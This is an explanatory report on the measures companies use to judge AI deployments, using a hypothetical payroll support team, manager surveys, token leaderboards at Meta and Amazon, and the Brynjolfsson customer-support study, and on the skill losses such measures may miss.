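# What companies measure when they judge AI deployments, and what those measures miss

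## What can a company measure about an AI deployment, and what might it lose?

A company deploys AI when it introduces an artificial intelligence tool into its ordinary work. In recent years this has usually been a generative tool, which produces text, code or images on request. It might draft replies to customers, summarise meetings or write parts of a program. To judge whether the tool works, companies mostly look at how many employees use it, how much faster the work goes, how good the results are and what it costs. Researchers who study AI at work have relied on much the same measures.

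Another worry is that staff who rely on the tool could gradually lose abilities the company depends on, without any change in the usual figures. Whether this worry is justified is an empirical question, and weighing the evidence requires some terms from accounting, psychology and experimental design.

### Four families of measures

A hypothetical company sells payroll software to small businesses. Its forty support agents answer customers' written questions, which the company logs as tickets. In January the company gives the agents an AI assistant that reads each ticket and drafts a reply. The agent sends the draft as is, edits it first or discards it. By April the company could report four kinds of numbers.

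*Usage* measures track how much people use AI by counting licences, log-ins, prompts, or tokens (the word fragments AI suppliers use to meter text). Here, 36 of the 40 agents opened the assistant last week. That figure doesn't measure results, since an agent who discards every draft counts the same as one who sends them all.

*Speed and volume* measures cover time saved and output per hour. For example, the average agent might have closed four tickets an hour before the deployment and five after it. Call centres often measure average handle time, which is the average length of a contact. TechTarget, a trade publisher, warns that putting too much weight on handle time can push agents to rush calls and leave customers' problems unsolved, so companies need to measure quality as well as speed.

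*Quality* measures include customer satisfaction scores, supervisors' grades and the share of tickets that customers reopen. For example, customers might reopen 8% of tickets both before and after a company deploys an assistant.

*Money* measures convert the other measures into costs and returns. If an agent costs $30 an hour, the labour cost per ticket has fallen from $7.50 to $6.00. If the assistant costs 40 cents a ticket, the net saving is $1.10 a ticket, or $330,000 a year on 300,000 tickets. The company gains that sum only if it pays for fewer hours or finds worthwhile work for agents to do in the hours saved.

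The deployment looks successful on these four figures, and perhaps it is. But they all measure what the agents and the assistant did together over some period. They don't measure what the agents could do on their own in April.

### Flows and stocks

A flow is an amount per unit of time, such as tickets closed this week, while a stock is a level at a given moment, such as what the team knows how to do on 1 April. *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage* (Dierickx and Cool, 1989) illustrates the difference with a bathtub. The water level is a firm's know-how, the water from the tap is research spending, and the leak is know-how going out of date. A manager can change research spending at once, but the firm's know-how takes time to respond.

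In their work on how firms stay ahead of rivals, Dierickx and Cool counted firm-specific skills among the assets a firm must build because it cannot buy them. They also argued that rushing is inefficient. A business student, for example, may not learn as much in a one-year programme as in a two-year one, even if every other input is doubled. If the same is true of a support team, a company that let the team's skills decline could not restore them quickly by paying for more training.

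A stock such as a team's skill can change slowly. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the team's skill stands at 100, practice on the job adds 10 units a year, and forgetting and departures remove a tenth of the level each year. The level holds steady. If the assistant then halves the practice, so that it adds only 5 units a year, the level falls to 95 after one year and about 80 after five, and eventually settles at 50. A company that checked after the first quarter would find almost no change. This example assumes that the assistant reduces practice. An assistant that explained its drafts to the agents might instead increase the skill they gain each year.

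Nearly all business measures record flows, partly because flows are easier to measure. Ticketing software automatically stamps a time on every ticket, whereas finding out what an agent can do requires a test. Accounting rules also favor flows. A balance sheet lists stocks such as cash and buildings, but staff skill rarely qualifies. IAS 38, the international standard on intangible assets, requires a company to control an asset before listing it. The standard, which the Australian standard-setter incorporates into its own rules (AASB, 2020), states that a company "usually has insufficient control" over the benefits it expects from a skilled team or from training. Companies therefore normally record training as an expense in the year it happens, and losing the skill later triggers no write-down because it was never listed as an asset.

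That treatment is under review, though skill is not a high priority. The IASB, the board that issues IAS 38, decided on 19 November 2026 to start work on what companies must disclose and which assets they may recognise, according to its *Intangible Assets* project page. Earlier that year, the IASB staff paper *Exploring user information needs* (2026) reported that investors consider employees' expertise when they value a company, but that only a few wanted figures on such things in the financial statements. Some investors regard judging that expertise as their own job.

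### Three things a company might lose

**Tacit knowledge** is know-how that people use but cannot fully write down, or what the philosopher Michael Polanyi, in *Tacit Knowing* (1962), called "things that we know but cannot tell". People ride bicycles with no idea, or a wrong idea, of how they keep their balance. Polanyi applied the same point to professional judgement. A medical textbook lists the symptoms of each disease, but the list is useless to students until they have learnt to apply it at the bedside.

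At the payroll company, a customer writes that last night's pay run failed, and the assistant drafts a sensible reply advising the customer to run it again. An experienced agent reads the message, feels uneasy, asks one question first and learns that half the payments had gone through. A second run would have paid those employees twice. The agent can later point to a phrase or two that seemed wrong, but could not have written the rule in advance.

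Tacit knowledge is a matter of degree. Polanyi accepted that close study can reveal some of the hidden elements of a skill, so a company that records what it reveals can pass on part of what its best agents know. On his account, learners must get the rest from practice, because even good instruction leaves a gap that they have to close by their own effort. Polanyi argues from examples and philosophical analysis, and he offers no way to measure how much of a given job is tacit.

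**Error-catching ability** is the share of real mistakes that a person or team detects, judged together with how often they raise false alarms. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 drafts contain a serious mistake, such as last year's tax threshold. One agent flags 40 of the 50 and wrongly flags 20 of the 950 sound drafts. Another flags 45 of the 50, but also 300 sound ones. The second agent catches five more mistakes but is probably less useful, because they raise 280 more false alarms. An agent who flagged every draft would catch every mistake but be useless as a checker. Error-catching ability matters more once a machine writes the first draft, but the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in the 1980s that automation also removes the practice people need to maintain it.

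**Institutional memory** is knowledge held in an organisation's people, routines and records that survives when individuals leave. Before any software upgrade, the payroll company's agents export the customer's holiday records. The company added this step six years ago, after an upgrade erased those records for a dozen customers. Both agents who handled the problem have left, but the step is still on the checklist, and new agents read an account of the incident in their first week. If that account disappears, the checklist will still work until somebody in a hurry deletes the step because it looks pointless.

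These losses can happen separately. A team might keep excellent records while its members get worse at spotting a bad draft, or it might have several excellent checkers whose knowledge is lost when they leave.

### Assisted and unassisted performance

*Assisted performance* is how well a person does a task with the AI tool. *Unassisted performance* is how well the same person does it once the tool is gone, and it is the test of retained skill. *Partners in Cognition*, by Salomon, Perkins and Globerson, makes a similar distinction for computer tools much older than today's assistants. It separates effects *with* a technology, which occur while people work with it, from effects *of* it, which carry over when they work without it.

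The payroll agents close five tickets an hour with the assistant, but that figure doesn't show how many they would close without it. If the assistant went down for a day, they might close four and a half an hour, having picked up good habits from its drafts. They might also close four, as before, or three. A fall below four could come from *deskilling*, in which experienced agents lose a skill through lack of practice, or from *never-skilling*, in which newcomers fail to acquire it because the assistant does the work that would have taught them.

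People who perform well with help may not be learning. Psychologists have tested the link between performance and learning for decades, mostly without AI. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015) reviewed the experiments in *Learning Versus Performance*. They define *learning* as relatively permanent changes that support later recall and use in new situations, and *performance* as what an observer can measure during training or just after it. They conclude that performance is often an unreliable measure of learning.

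One experiment they describe took place at the British postal service, which wanted its staff to learn to type new postcodes. The psychologists Baddeley and Longman varied how many hours a day the staff practised. Those who crammed reached any given standard in fewer days, but those who spread their practice out retained the skill better. A manager who looked only at the number of days would have chosen the schedule that led to worse retention.

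Research on guidance is closer to AI assistance. In a 1968 experiment by Baker, people practised following a moving target with a joystick, some with another person physically guiding their movements. The guided group did better in training and on tests soon afterwards. Six weeks later the unguided group did better, and the guided group had retained no more than people who had only watched. Scores can also understate learning. Soderstrom and Bjork describe older experiments in which people went on learning while fatigue kept their scores flat.

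Asking staff how they feel about their skills does not solve the problem. Ghodsian, Bjork and Benjamin (1997) warned that job trainees misjudge their own knowledge and capabilities, and can prefer worse training as a result.

It is uncertain how far these findings apply to AI assistants. Most of the experiments used simple movements or lists of words, and their participants were learning something new, unlike an agent with ten years in the job. Drafting text for someone also differs from guiding their hand on a joystick. The research gives good reason not to judge people's retained skill by their assisted work, but it does not establish that AI assistance erodes skill.

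The direct remedy is to measure both. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), a paper on how firms should invest in skills as AI improves, proposes estimating a worker's skill from *holdout tasks*, which staff deliberately do without AI. A single test estimates the worker's skill at that time. To estimate how fast skill grows or erodes, a company needs to test the same workers repeatedly and record how much they relied on the AI between tests.

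### Individual, organisation, and people with AI

*When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026) extends the distinction from single workers to whole companies. It uses the term *cognitive capital* for the stock of knowledge, abilities and practices that lets a person or an organisation learn, exercise judgement and adapt. It separates three things a company could assess, and the right-hand column applies them to the payroll company.

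| Object | What Riva and colleagues would assess | In the support team |
|---|---|---|
| The individual | Unassisted performance, retention, use of skills on new problems, error detection | Does an agent spot the risk of paying people twice with no prompt from the assistant? |
| The organisation | Transfer of knowledge between teams, continuity after staff leave, diversity of solutions | Does the reason for exporting holiday records outlast the people who learnt it? |
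| People and AI together | Joint output, reliability, quality of oversight, dependence on the tool | How many tickets do agents close with the assistant, and do they notice when it fails? |

The four families of measures fall almost entirely in the bottom row. A company can improve there while getting worse in the rows above, and the improvement may be worth the loss. Riva and colleagues test whether an organisation can still access, control, check and transfer what it knows, wherever that knowledge is held, so they don't treat every move of knowledge from people into software as a loss. An incident log that agents can search might pass this test more easily than the memory of one long-serving colleague.

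Riva and colleagues also say that organisations track productivity, satisfaction and staff turnover but rarely whether competence is growing or shrinking. That is plausible, but they cite no survey of companies to support it. Their article is a selective review that proposes a framework, and they acknowledge that validated measures for all three objects still have to be developed. Part of their funding came from a consultancy engagement with Ernst & Young, which sells advice on such matters.

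### How a study isolates the effect of a tool

If the payroll team closes more tickets in April than in December, the assistant may be the cause, or the questions may have been easier in April. A *randomised trial* separates these explanations by choosing at random which agents get the assistant. The groups are then alike on average in skill, motivation and everything else, so the assistant is the cause of any difference between them larger than luck would produce.

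Companies often prefer a *staggered rollout*, in which groups get the tool at different dates and those still waiting serve as the comparison. This fits how firms already introduce software. The evidence is weaker if managers choose the order, since they may start with their most enthusiastic teams, and researchers then have to check that the groups were following similar trends before they got the tool. A staggered rollout can also miss slow losses, because no comparison group is left once the last group has the tool, which may be only a few months in.

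To compare results across different jobs, researchers often express effects in *standard deviations* (SD), a unit based on how much individual results vary. If agents average four tickets an hour with a standard deviation of one, a gain of half a ticket is 0.5 SD. If results follow the usual bell curve, that gain would move an agent from the middle of the original group to about the 69th percentile, while a gain of 0.2 SD would move the same agent to about the 58th. The same half-ticket gain is a larger effect in a team whose members work at similar speeds, because the standard deviation is smaller.

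A strong study design makes results reliable only for the comparison the study makes. Even a flawless randomised trial of the payroll assistant would measure only the agents' assisted performance if it counted tickets with the assistant switched on. To measure their unassisted performance, somebody would have to switch the assistant off and count again.

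## Which numbers do companies use to judge AI?

Companies publish little about how they judge their own AI tools, so outsiders rely mostly on surveys of managers. Many of these surveys come from consultancies and market analysts that also sell advice on AI, and so profit when executives decide they need help with it. The surveys are still worth reading, but the exact question asked matters, because a manager's beliefs about an AI tool can differ a lot from what the company measures.

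### What managers say they measure

The technology analyst firm Futurum Group asked 830 IT decision-makers how they mainly measure return on investment (ROI), the net gain from spending as a share of its cost. In *Enterprise AI ROI Shifts as Agentic Priorities Surge* (2026), it reported that the share naming productivity gains fell from 23.8% to 18.0%, while the share naming direct financial impact nearly doubled, to 21.7%. Futurum concluded that buyers now want to see AI's effect in profit figures.

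A change in the questionnaire may explain part of that shift. The earlier survey offered one financial answer, "overall financial performance". The new one offered two, revenue growth (10.6%) and profitability (11.1%), which Futurum added together. Two answers can attract more people than one. Separately, each trailed both productivity and efficiency improvements (19.2%). Customer experience fell from 11.1% to 8.2%. The safest reading is that IT buyers disagree about the main measure, and that no more than about a fifth of them chose any one of these answers.

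Productivity is still the most common reason for buying AI. In Foundry's *AI Priorities Study* (2026), 55% of respondents named more productive employees as a business objective of their AI projects, far more than named any other. This is compatible with Futurum's result, since a company can buy a tool to save time and later judge it on profit.

The consultancy KPMG asked British leaders how confident they were that they could measure AI's return. KPMG's *Making AI scale across the enterprise* (2026) reports that 76% were confident about productivity, 71% about performance and 67% about decision-making. ITPro's *ROI is about more than profitability when it comes to AI adoption* adds, from the same survey, 64% for profitability and only 14% for better analytics in business decisions. The large gap between decision-making and the analytics behind it is odd, and the answers may depend heavily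 on wording. The British sample was just over 100 people, so chance could explain gaps of a few points. The survey also asked only about confidence, so a leader who felt able to measure a return may never have measured it.

### Where the numbers come from

The table shows how a company typically produces each figure, and one way in which the figure could improve although the work did not.

| Number | Where it comes from | How it can improve without better work |
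|---|---|---|
| Licences and tokens | The supplier's billing records | Staff run the tool on pointless tasks |
| Hours saved | Staff estimate how long their work would have taken without AI | Staff guess high to please a manager |
| Output per head | Sales or finished work, divided by the number of employees | The company replaces employees with contractors |
| Customer scores | Ratings from customers who answer a survey | Unhappy customers stop answering |
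| Cost per case | Spending divided by cases closed | A bad answer brings the customer back, and the software counts two cheap cases |
| Profit attribution | Managers estimate what profit would have been without AI | Managers credit AI with a gain that had another cause |

Token counts are the easiest to get, since the supplier's system logs every request. Cost per case is harder to calculate because it depends on knowing what the AI costs. Only 35% of the leaders in KPMG's *Global AI Pulse* (2026), an international survey, said they had full visibility into their AI operating costs.

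Hours saved is the weakest of the six measures because it relies on a guess. An employee who wrote a report with AI in 40 minutes has to estimate how long it would have taken without AI. These estimates can be badly wrong. In one trial, software developers were wrong even about whether AI had made them faster.

Self-reported savings can also grow when employees' skills decline. Suppose the employee really would have needed 60 minutes without AI and needs 40 with it, a saving of 20 minutes. After two years of relying on the tool, the employee might need 80 minutes without it and still 40 with it. The employee would then honestly report saving 40 minutes, twice as much as before, although the work takes just as long and the employee has become worse at it. A company could see its reported savings rise every year without being able to tell whether the tool was improving or the staff were losing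 skill.

### The gap between productivity and profit

The consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June 2026. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 80% of those who use AI in their jobs said it had improved their own productivity. Only 37% of respondents attributed any of their organisation's operating profit, measured as earnings before interest and taxes (EBIT), to AI, about the same as a year earlier. About 6% credited AI with at least 5% of EBIT and also described its impact as significant.

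*80% of employees feel more productive from AI* (Loran, 2026), an opinion piece by a board adviser, treats the 80% figure as a finding about employees in general. But of the 1,490 people who answered the question about their own use, 1,078 (72%) were executives or senior managers, and only 195 were individual contributors, meaning staff who manage nobody. McKinsey found similar answers at every level, so the error may not change the percentage much, but 195 people is weak evidence about the world's office workers.

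The survey doesn't establish Loran's further inference that nearly two in three organisations have made no profit from the benefits their staff perceive. Someone who saves ten minutes a week can truthfully report higher productivity, even though the saving is too small to detect in the company's profits. A manager might also decline to attribute profit to AI because nobody at the company has tried to calculate its contribution. Tinkoff and colleagues found that the 6% of respondents they classed as "high performers" were twice as likely as the others to have a defined process for measuring AI's impact.

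KPMG's international survey of 2,145 senior leaders found an even wider gap. 76% agreed that AI was "currently delivering meaningful business value", but only 7% chose "established ROI" when asked which of six phases best described their organisation. Each leader could choose only one phase, so a leader whose company had good returns but was still extending AI to new departments might well have chosen "driving adoption". KPMG describes established ROI as meaningful outcomes with tangible growth, and sets no minimum figure.

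Economists at central banks and universities, who have less commercial interest in the answer, have also run surveys. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten reported that AI had had no impact on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. According to NDTV's *Over 90% Of Companies Admit AI Has Done Nothing For Employment*, the survey defined productivity as the volume of sales per employee, so time that staff saved would not count unless sales per employee rose. Many firms had also only recently bought AI tools, so the three-year period included time before they had them.

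AI suppliers get very different answers. In a survey by Google Cloud, which sells AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own), 94% of respondents said agents contributed to both cost savings and revenue. The two surveys covered different people and topics, so they don't strictly contradict each other. But the economists' survey is much better evidence on whether AI has changed the typical firm's output, because the economists sought a representative sample and asked about the firm's results.

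Researchers at Duke University and the Federal Reserve Banks of Atlanta and Richmond surveyed 734 executives for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026). The executives reported larger gains in labour productivity than the researchers calculated from the firms' reported revenue growth. The researchers think this is probably because a firm may improve its products or processes well before customers pay more for them. That is plausible, and something similar happened with earlier technologies. Executives could also be overestimating the gains, and only later revenue figures can separate the two explanations.

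Another explanation is that the time saved doesn't produce useful results. Brian Elliott, a workplace consultant, says in *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026) that AI has made writing code faster but has not sped up working out what to do with it. If a company approves new features only at a monthly meeting, finishing the code two days earlier usually doesn't get a feature to customers any sooner. At a dinner for personnel executives that Peck attended, one guest described inheriting a $10 million AI bill with no clear account of what the money had achieved.

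Company accounts are too coarse to show whether AI has helped. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) compares revenue per employee at large American companies from 2016 to 2025 and finds that it was not uniformly higher at firms that had adopted AI more deeply. Prices, mergers and layoffs also change revenue per employee, and could easily hide a gain of one or two percent from AI.

### A return calculation

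Companies often need a figure for the return on AI before the return appears in their accounts, and they can easily calculate one from the hours staff say they save. In an invented example, a company buys an AI assistant for 1,000 office staff at $30 a month each, or $360,000 a year. In a survey, the staff report that it saves them two hours a week on average. They work 46 weeks a year, and an hour of their time costs the company $60.

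The assistant then saves 1,000 × 2 × 46 = 92,000 hours a year. At $60 an hour, that is worth $5.52 million. After paying for the licences, the company gains $5.16 million, or more than $14 for every dollar it spent.

As at the payroll company, the saved hours are worth that much only if the company puts them to use, and some will go into longer breaks, extra meetings or polishing documents that were already good enough. If a quarter of the hours become useful work, the benefit is $1.38 million and the net gain is $1.02 million, which is still a good return on $360,000. The company breaks even if only 6.5% of the hours become useful work.

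The result is much less favorable when the company pays for AI by the token. Jue Wang, a consultant at Bain, gave the example of $200 per developer per month in ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026). At that price, AI would cost this company $2.4 million a year.

| Assumptions | Value of time | Cost of AI | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every reported hour counts, $30 a month | $5.52 million | $0.36 million | +$5.16 million |
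| A quarter of the hours count, $30 a month | $1.38 million | $0.36 million | +$1.02 million |
| A quarter of the hours count, $200 a month | $1.38 million | $2.40 million | −$1.02 million |

The same tool can make the company $5 million or lose it $1 million, depending on two numbers that many companies don't know. If staff report twice what they actually save, every figure in the second column should be halved.

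This calculation does not include changes in staff skill. On the middle assumptions, the net gain would be $1.02 million whether the staff could still do their jobs just as well without the assistant at the end of the year or half of them could no longer do their jobs without it. The calculation also leaves out any improvement in skill from using the tool, so it could understate the return as easily as overstate it.

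### Companies that ranked staff by AI use

Some technology companies have also ranked employees by how many tokens they use. Munis (2026), in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*, reported that an employee at Meta built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics" for the company's more than 85,000 staff. It displayed the 250 heaviest users and gave them titles such as "Token Legend". Total use passed 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. The top user averaged 281 billion tokens, which Munis estimated could have cost Meta more than $1.4 million. Some employees left AI agents running for hours to raise their totals, a practice known as "tokenmaxxing".

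The leaderboard came down two days after the press revealed it. Its creator blamed the leak of internal data, and Meta said it had not asked for the removal. The episode shows that staff will inflate a token count for fun and status, but it doesn't show that Meta considered the ranking a failure. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, defended heavy token use, saying the company's best engineer spent the equivalent of a salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive as a result.

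Amazon ranked staff by their activity in Kiro, its AI tool for developers, on a leaderboard called Kirorank. Employees ran AI on trivial tasks to raise their rank, according to Roytburg (2026), in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*. Amazon had told them that token use would not affect performance reviews, but several suspected that managers were watching anyway. One employee admitted to cheating after a manager complained that they weren't using AI enough, according to 404 Media's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard after employees cheated*. Amazon closed the ranking, saying it had succeeded in encouraging people to use AI. Several employees thought the real reasons were cheating and cost.

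Amazon kept measuring AI use but changed how it does so. It wants more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week, and it now tracks "normalised deployments". *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026) describes this as a measure of engineers who regularly use AI to write useful code. It should be harder to inflate than a token count, but it still depends on someone's judgment of which code is useful.

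Amazon's senior engineers defended usage measures in an October 2026 memo to the company's developers, published in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026). They call token counts and similar measures "deeply flawed" and would rather judge people by long-term outcomes. But outcomes arrive late and are hard to trace to a cause, and the engineers say that usage has so far correlated well with the results that matter. They advise managers to look at teams with very low or very high use. Teams with very low use may have a good reason, which they should write down, while teams with very high use should be delivering correspondingly more.

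This is a reasonable way to use a bad measure, and better than a public ranking. But the correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the memo includes no figures for it and the strongest teams may have adopted AI first, in which case they would have delivered more anyway.

Many employers have since moved from encouraging heavy use to limiting it. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta, Uber and AT&T were capping staff use by June. Yet McKinsey's list of best practices includes making employees' use of AI a factor in performance management. This advice is based on a finding that high-performing companies do this more often, but there were only 92 of them, and managers who reward AI use may also be more inclined to credit AI with profits.

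### What happens when a measure becomes a target

The Amazon case is an example of Goodhart's law, commonly stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart made the point about monetary policy in the 1970s. Before Amazon ranked anyone, a high token count probably meant that an engineer had found uses for AI. Once a high count brought status, it could also mean that the engineer was wasting tokens to raise it, and a manager could no longer tell the difference.

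Better measures are harder to fake. Scott Wu, chief executive of the AI coding company Cognition, argues for judging employees on output instead of tokens (Rogelberg, 2026, *Cognition CEO says tech companies got ‘carried away’ with token leaderboards*). But even a measure that nobody can fake may do harm if it covers only part of the job. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom proved a result of this kind in 1991.

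In Holmström and Milgrom's model, a worker divides effort between two tasks. Both are valuable to the employer, who can measure only the first. The worker earns a fixed salary plus a bonus for each unit of effort on the measured task. In the simplest case, the worker cares only about pay and how tiring the total effort is. Moving an hour from the second task to the first is no more tiring and earns a bonus, so any bonus above zero leads the worker to abandon the second task. With no bonus, the worker has no reason to prefer either task and is willing to split the time as the employer asks. Holmström and Milgrom assume that people will do a fair amount of work for a salary alone. If the company cannot do without the second task, its best policy may therefore be to pay no bonus, even when it can measure the first task perfectly.

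Suppose agents at the payroll company earn a bonus of $2 a ticket. An agent who closes four tickets an hour gives up $8 by spending an hour writing up an unusual case for colleagues. With the AI assistant, the agent closes five tickets an hour, so the same hour costs $10. Even with the bonus unchanged, the assistant has made it more expensive for agents to do work that nobody counts, such as coaching a newcomer or checking a plausible draft twice.

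The result depends on the two tasks competing for effort. If closing tickets with the assistant also taught agents to recognise strange cases, a bonus for tickets could increase effort on both tasks. Many people also write up strange cases because they care about their colleagues, whatever the bonus. The press reports on Meta and Amazon document inflated token counts but don't document a decline in coaching or checking, so this second kind of harm remains a prediction for those companies.

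### Whether surveys ask about retained skill

McKinsey's questionnaire comes closest to measuring how AI affects people's skills. It listed possible experiences for AI users to choose from, and about half chose "develop new skills". Another option was "hurts my ability to think critically". Both answers are opinions, and people misjudge their own abilities, as Ghodsian, Bjork and Benjamin warned about job trainees. The new skill may also be in using AI. An accountant who has learnt to write good prompts but forgotten how to reconcile a ledger by hand could truthfully choose both options.

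The other surveys are further from measuring what staff can do without AI. The measures in Futurum's announcement are productivity, efficiency, revenue, profitability and customer experience. KPMG found that 61% of British businesses were retraining their staff or planning to, but that figure doesn't measure what staff can do afterwards. The economists asked about jobs, output and productivity. Some companies may test their staff without AI and keep the results private, but these surveys don't show how many.

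## What did the customer support studies measure?

Customer support has produced some of the most detailed evidence on AI at work, partly because the software records every message and companies already score their agents. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by chat for a large American software company. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines. The customers were small businesses, and half their questions were about payroll, taxes or access to accounts.

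The agents' assistant ran on GPT-3, an OpenAI language model now several generations old. The supplier trained it further on the company's past chats, giving extra weight to those of the best agents. During a chat, the assistant suggested replies and linked to technical documents. Only the agents saw the suggestions, and they could edit or ignore them.

### How the researchers built the 15% figure

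The company introduced the assistant mostly between autumn 2020 and early 2021. Every agent first needed a three-hour training session, which only two people could run, so members of the same team started at different times. The average team had 5% of its agents using the assistant in October 2020 and 70% in January 2021. The researchers used this staggered rollout to compare agents with and without the assistant over the same months, adjusting for each agent's past results and months of experience.

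On average, agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour. The table shows how the company and the researchers calculated that figure and the others in the study.

| Outcome | How it works | Average change with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Handle time | Length of a chat from start to end | Down 3.7 minutes, from 43 |
| Chats per hour | Counts overlapping chats, since agents can serve several customers at once | Up 0.37, from 2.4 |
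| Resolution rate | An algorithm uses the chat text and the customer's later contacts to judge whether the agent solved the problem | Up 1.3 percentage points from 82%, which could be chance |
| Resolutions per hour | Chats per hour multiplied by the resolution rate | Up 0.30, from 1.97 |
| Customer satisfaction | In a survey of randomly chosen customers, the percentage who would recommend the agent minus the percentage who would not | No clear change, from about 80 |
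| Requests for a manager | Share of chats in which the customer asks for a supervisor | Down by almost a quarter |
| Staff turnover | Whether an agent leaves | Down about 10 percentage points from 25%, among agents with under six months' experience |

A rushed chat that solves nothing improves an agent's handle time but doesn't add to resolutions per hour. However, the researchers could calculate resolutions per hour for only a little over half of the monthly records they had on handle time, because some subcontractors didn't consistently record quality.

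The direction of the result is more certain than its size. Managers chose who got the tool first, and may have favoured agents who were already improving quickly. Other standard statistical methods in the appendix give gains of 11% to 29%. An earlier version of the paper, released by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in 2023, put the gain at nearly 14%, and that figure still circulates alongside the later one. The company also ran a small randomised pilot, but the researchers could not identify its control group, so they compared the 22 agents who got the tool with colleagues who didn't yet have it and found a gain of about 10%.

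The evidence on turnover is weaker. An agent leaves only once, so the researchers could not compare the same agent before and after getting the tool, and the company may have given the tool to people it expected to stay. If the result is right, it matters because a team that keeps its newer agents also keeps what they have learnt.

### Weak and strong agents

The researchers ranked agents by their speed, resolution rate and customer satisfaction before they got the assistant. With it, the bottom fifth resolved 36% more issues per hour. The gain for less skilled and less experienced agents more broadly was about 30%. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't.

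That last result measures how the newcomers performed with AI assistance. They may have known no more than any other agent with two months' experience, so a company could be wrong to conclude that the AI saved four months of training.

The top fifth of agents showed no significant change in resolutions per hour. They handled slightly more chats, but their resolution rates and customer satisfaction fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the AI's recommendations may have distracted these agents, or tempted them to send an adequate reply when they could have written a better one. Even so, their use of the recommendations grew over the months as quickly as their weaker colleagues' did.

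Support agents followed 38% of the AI tool's suggestions on average. That figure measures how much agents relied on the tool, but not how well they caught its errors, because the suggestions they rejected could have been good or bad.

### What happened when the assistant failed

The assistant sometimes failed without warning, for a few minutes to a few hours, and the researchers used these failures to study how agents performed without it. If agents had gained speed only by relying on the assistant, they should have slowed down whenever it stopped working.

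The researchers started with the supplier's reports of its most serious outages. On 10 September 2020, for example, an engineer crashed the system while testing how much traffic it could handle. The assistant normally offered no suggestion in 30% to 40% of chats, but during that outage the share rose to almost 100%. The agents did not choose when to work without help. If they had, they might have switched the tool off only for easy questions.

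The researchers then used each agent's chats from before the tool arrived as a baseline, again adjusting for experience and month. Chats were 10% to 15% shorter than that baseline when the assistant was working normally, and 15% to 25% shorter during outages. If agents had merely been copying suggestions, they should have returned to their old speed during the outages.

The timing also suggests that agents were learning, since copying good suggestions would have helped from the first day. When an outage came one month after agents got the tool, they were not much faster than before, but after three months they were clearly faster during outages. The improvement appeared among agents who had followed the most suggestions in their first month, and not among those who had followed the fewest. That fits the idea that agents learnt by trying suggestions and seeing how customers reacted, though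 people who learn quickly may also be more willing to take advice.

Taken literally, the estimates oddly imply that agents were at least as fast during outages as when they had the assistant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that outages were rare, the estimates are noisy, and customers may have asked different kinds of questions during outages. The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight.

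A more serious limit is that the outage test measured only speed. The company calculated resolution rates by the month, so nobody could tell whether the rate fell during a two-hour outage. Agents would have had shorter chats whether they had learnt to diagnose faults quickly or had stopped asking careful questions. A test that deliberately withdrew the AI could have scored the agents' answers as well as their speed.

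The test also cannot detect never-skilling, because it compares agents' work with the assistant to their own work before they had it. At least 296 of the 1,636 agents who used the assistant have no such earlier work in the data. Many of them probably had the assistant from their first day, and they are the most likely to have missed learning something.

The result may not carry over to current tools either. These agents got no suggestion in about a third of their chats and ignored most of the suggestions they got, so they still got plenty of practice writing their own replies. A current assistant can draft nearly every reply, and an agent who sends most of the drafts unchanged gets much less practice. The study also followed agents for months rather than years.

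Still, this is the best evidence from support work on what agents can do when the tool stops working, and it suggests that they learn from using it. It counts against the idea that a few months with an assistant makes experienced agents slower without it.

### Who solves the next new problem?

The assistant was good partly because it had learned from the best agents' chats. It picked up some of their tacit knowledge, such as when to ask a clarifying question or how to calm an angry customer, and passed some of this on to other agents. Before the rollout, the messages of high-skill and low-skill agents scored 0.55 on a standard measure of similarity, where 1 means identical in meaning. Among agents with the tool, the score rose to 0.61. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, since customers' questions also affect what agents write.

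A system trained on past chats can give little help with a problem that no agent has solved yet. Suppose a tax office changes a form and the company's software starts rejecting it. The best agent spends 90 minutes finding a workaround. The assistant learns the solution from that chat and saves 400 colleagues 20 minutes each, or about 133 hours in all. The company's measures would count the agent's chat as very slow and give the agent no credit for the time saved.

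The pay system would not have rewarded that agent either. Managers estimated that bonuses made up 20% to 40% of an agent's take-home pay, and agents earned them by hitting targets such as chats per hour or resolution rate. None of the study's measures track whether an agent's examples improve the assistant. Providing such examples is much like the unmeasured second task in Holmström and Milgrom's model.

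If the best agents increasingly send the assistant's replies, they will supply fewer new solutions for it to learn from. The researchers raise this as a risk for later versions of the tool but found no sign of it during the study. Agents who started with a more recently updated version gained about as much in their first month as those who had started earlier. A few months may be too short for such a decline to appear, and finding out whether a whole firm loses its experts' knowledge would take other evidence.

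There are also ways to avoid the problem. One manager told the researchers that some contact centres already ask their strongest agents to review the assistant's suggestions and write better ones, so a contribution that went uncounted becomes part of their job. Newer models may also be able to work out answers from the product's documentation without a human finding them first. The company would then depend less on its best agents for new solutions, but it would still need someone who could tell whether the model's answers were right.

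### Trials with newer models

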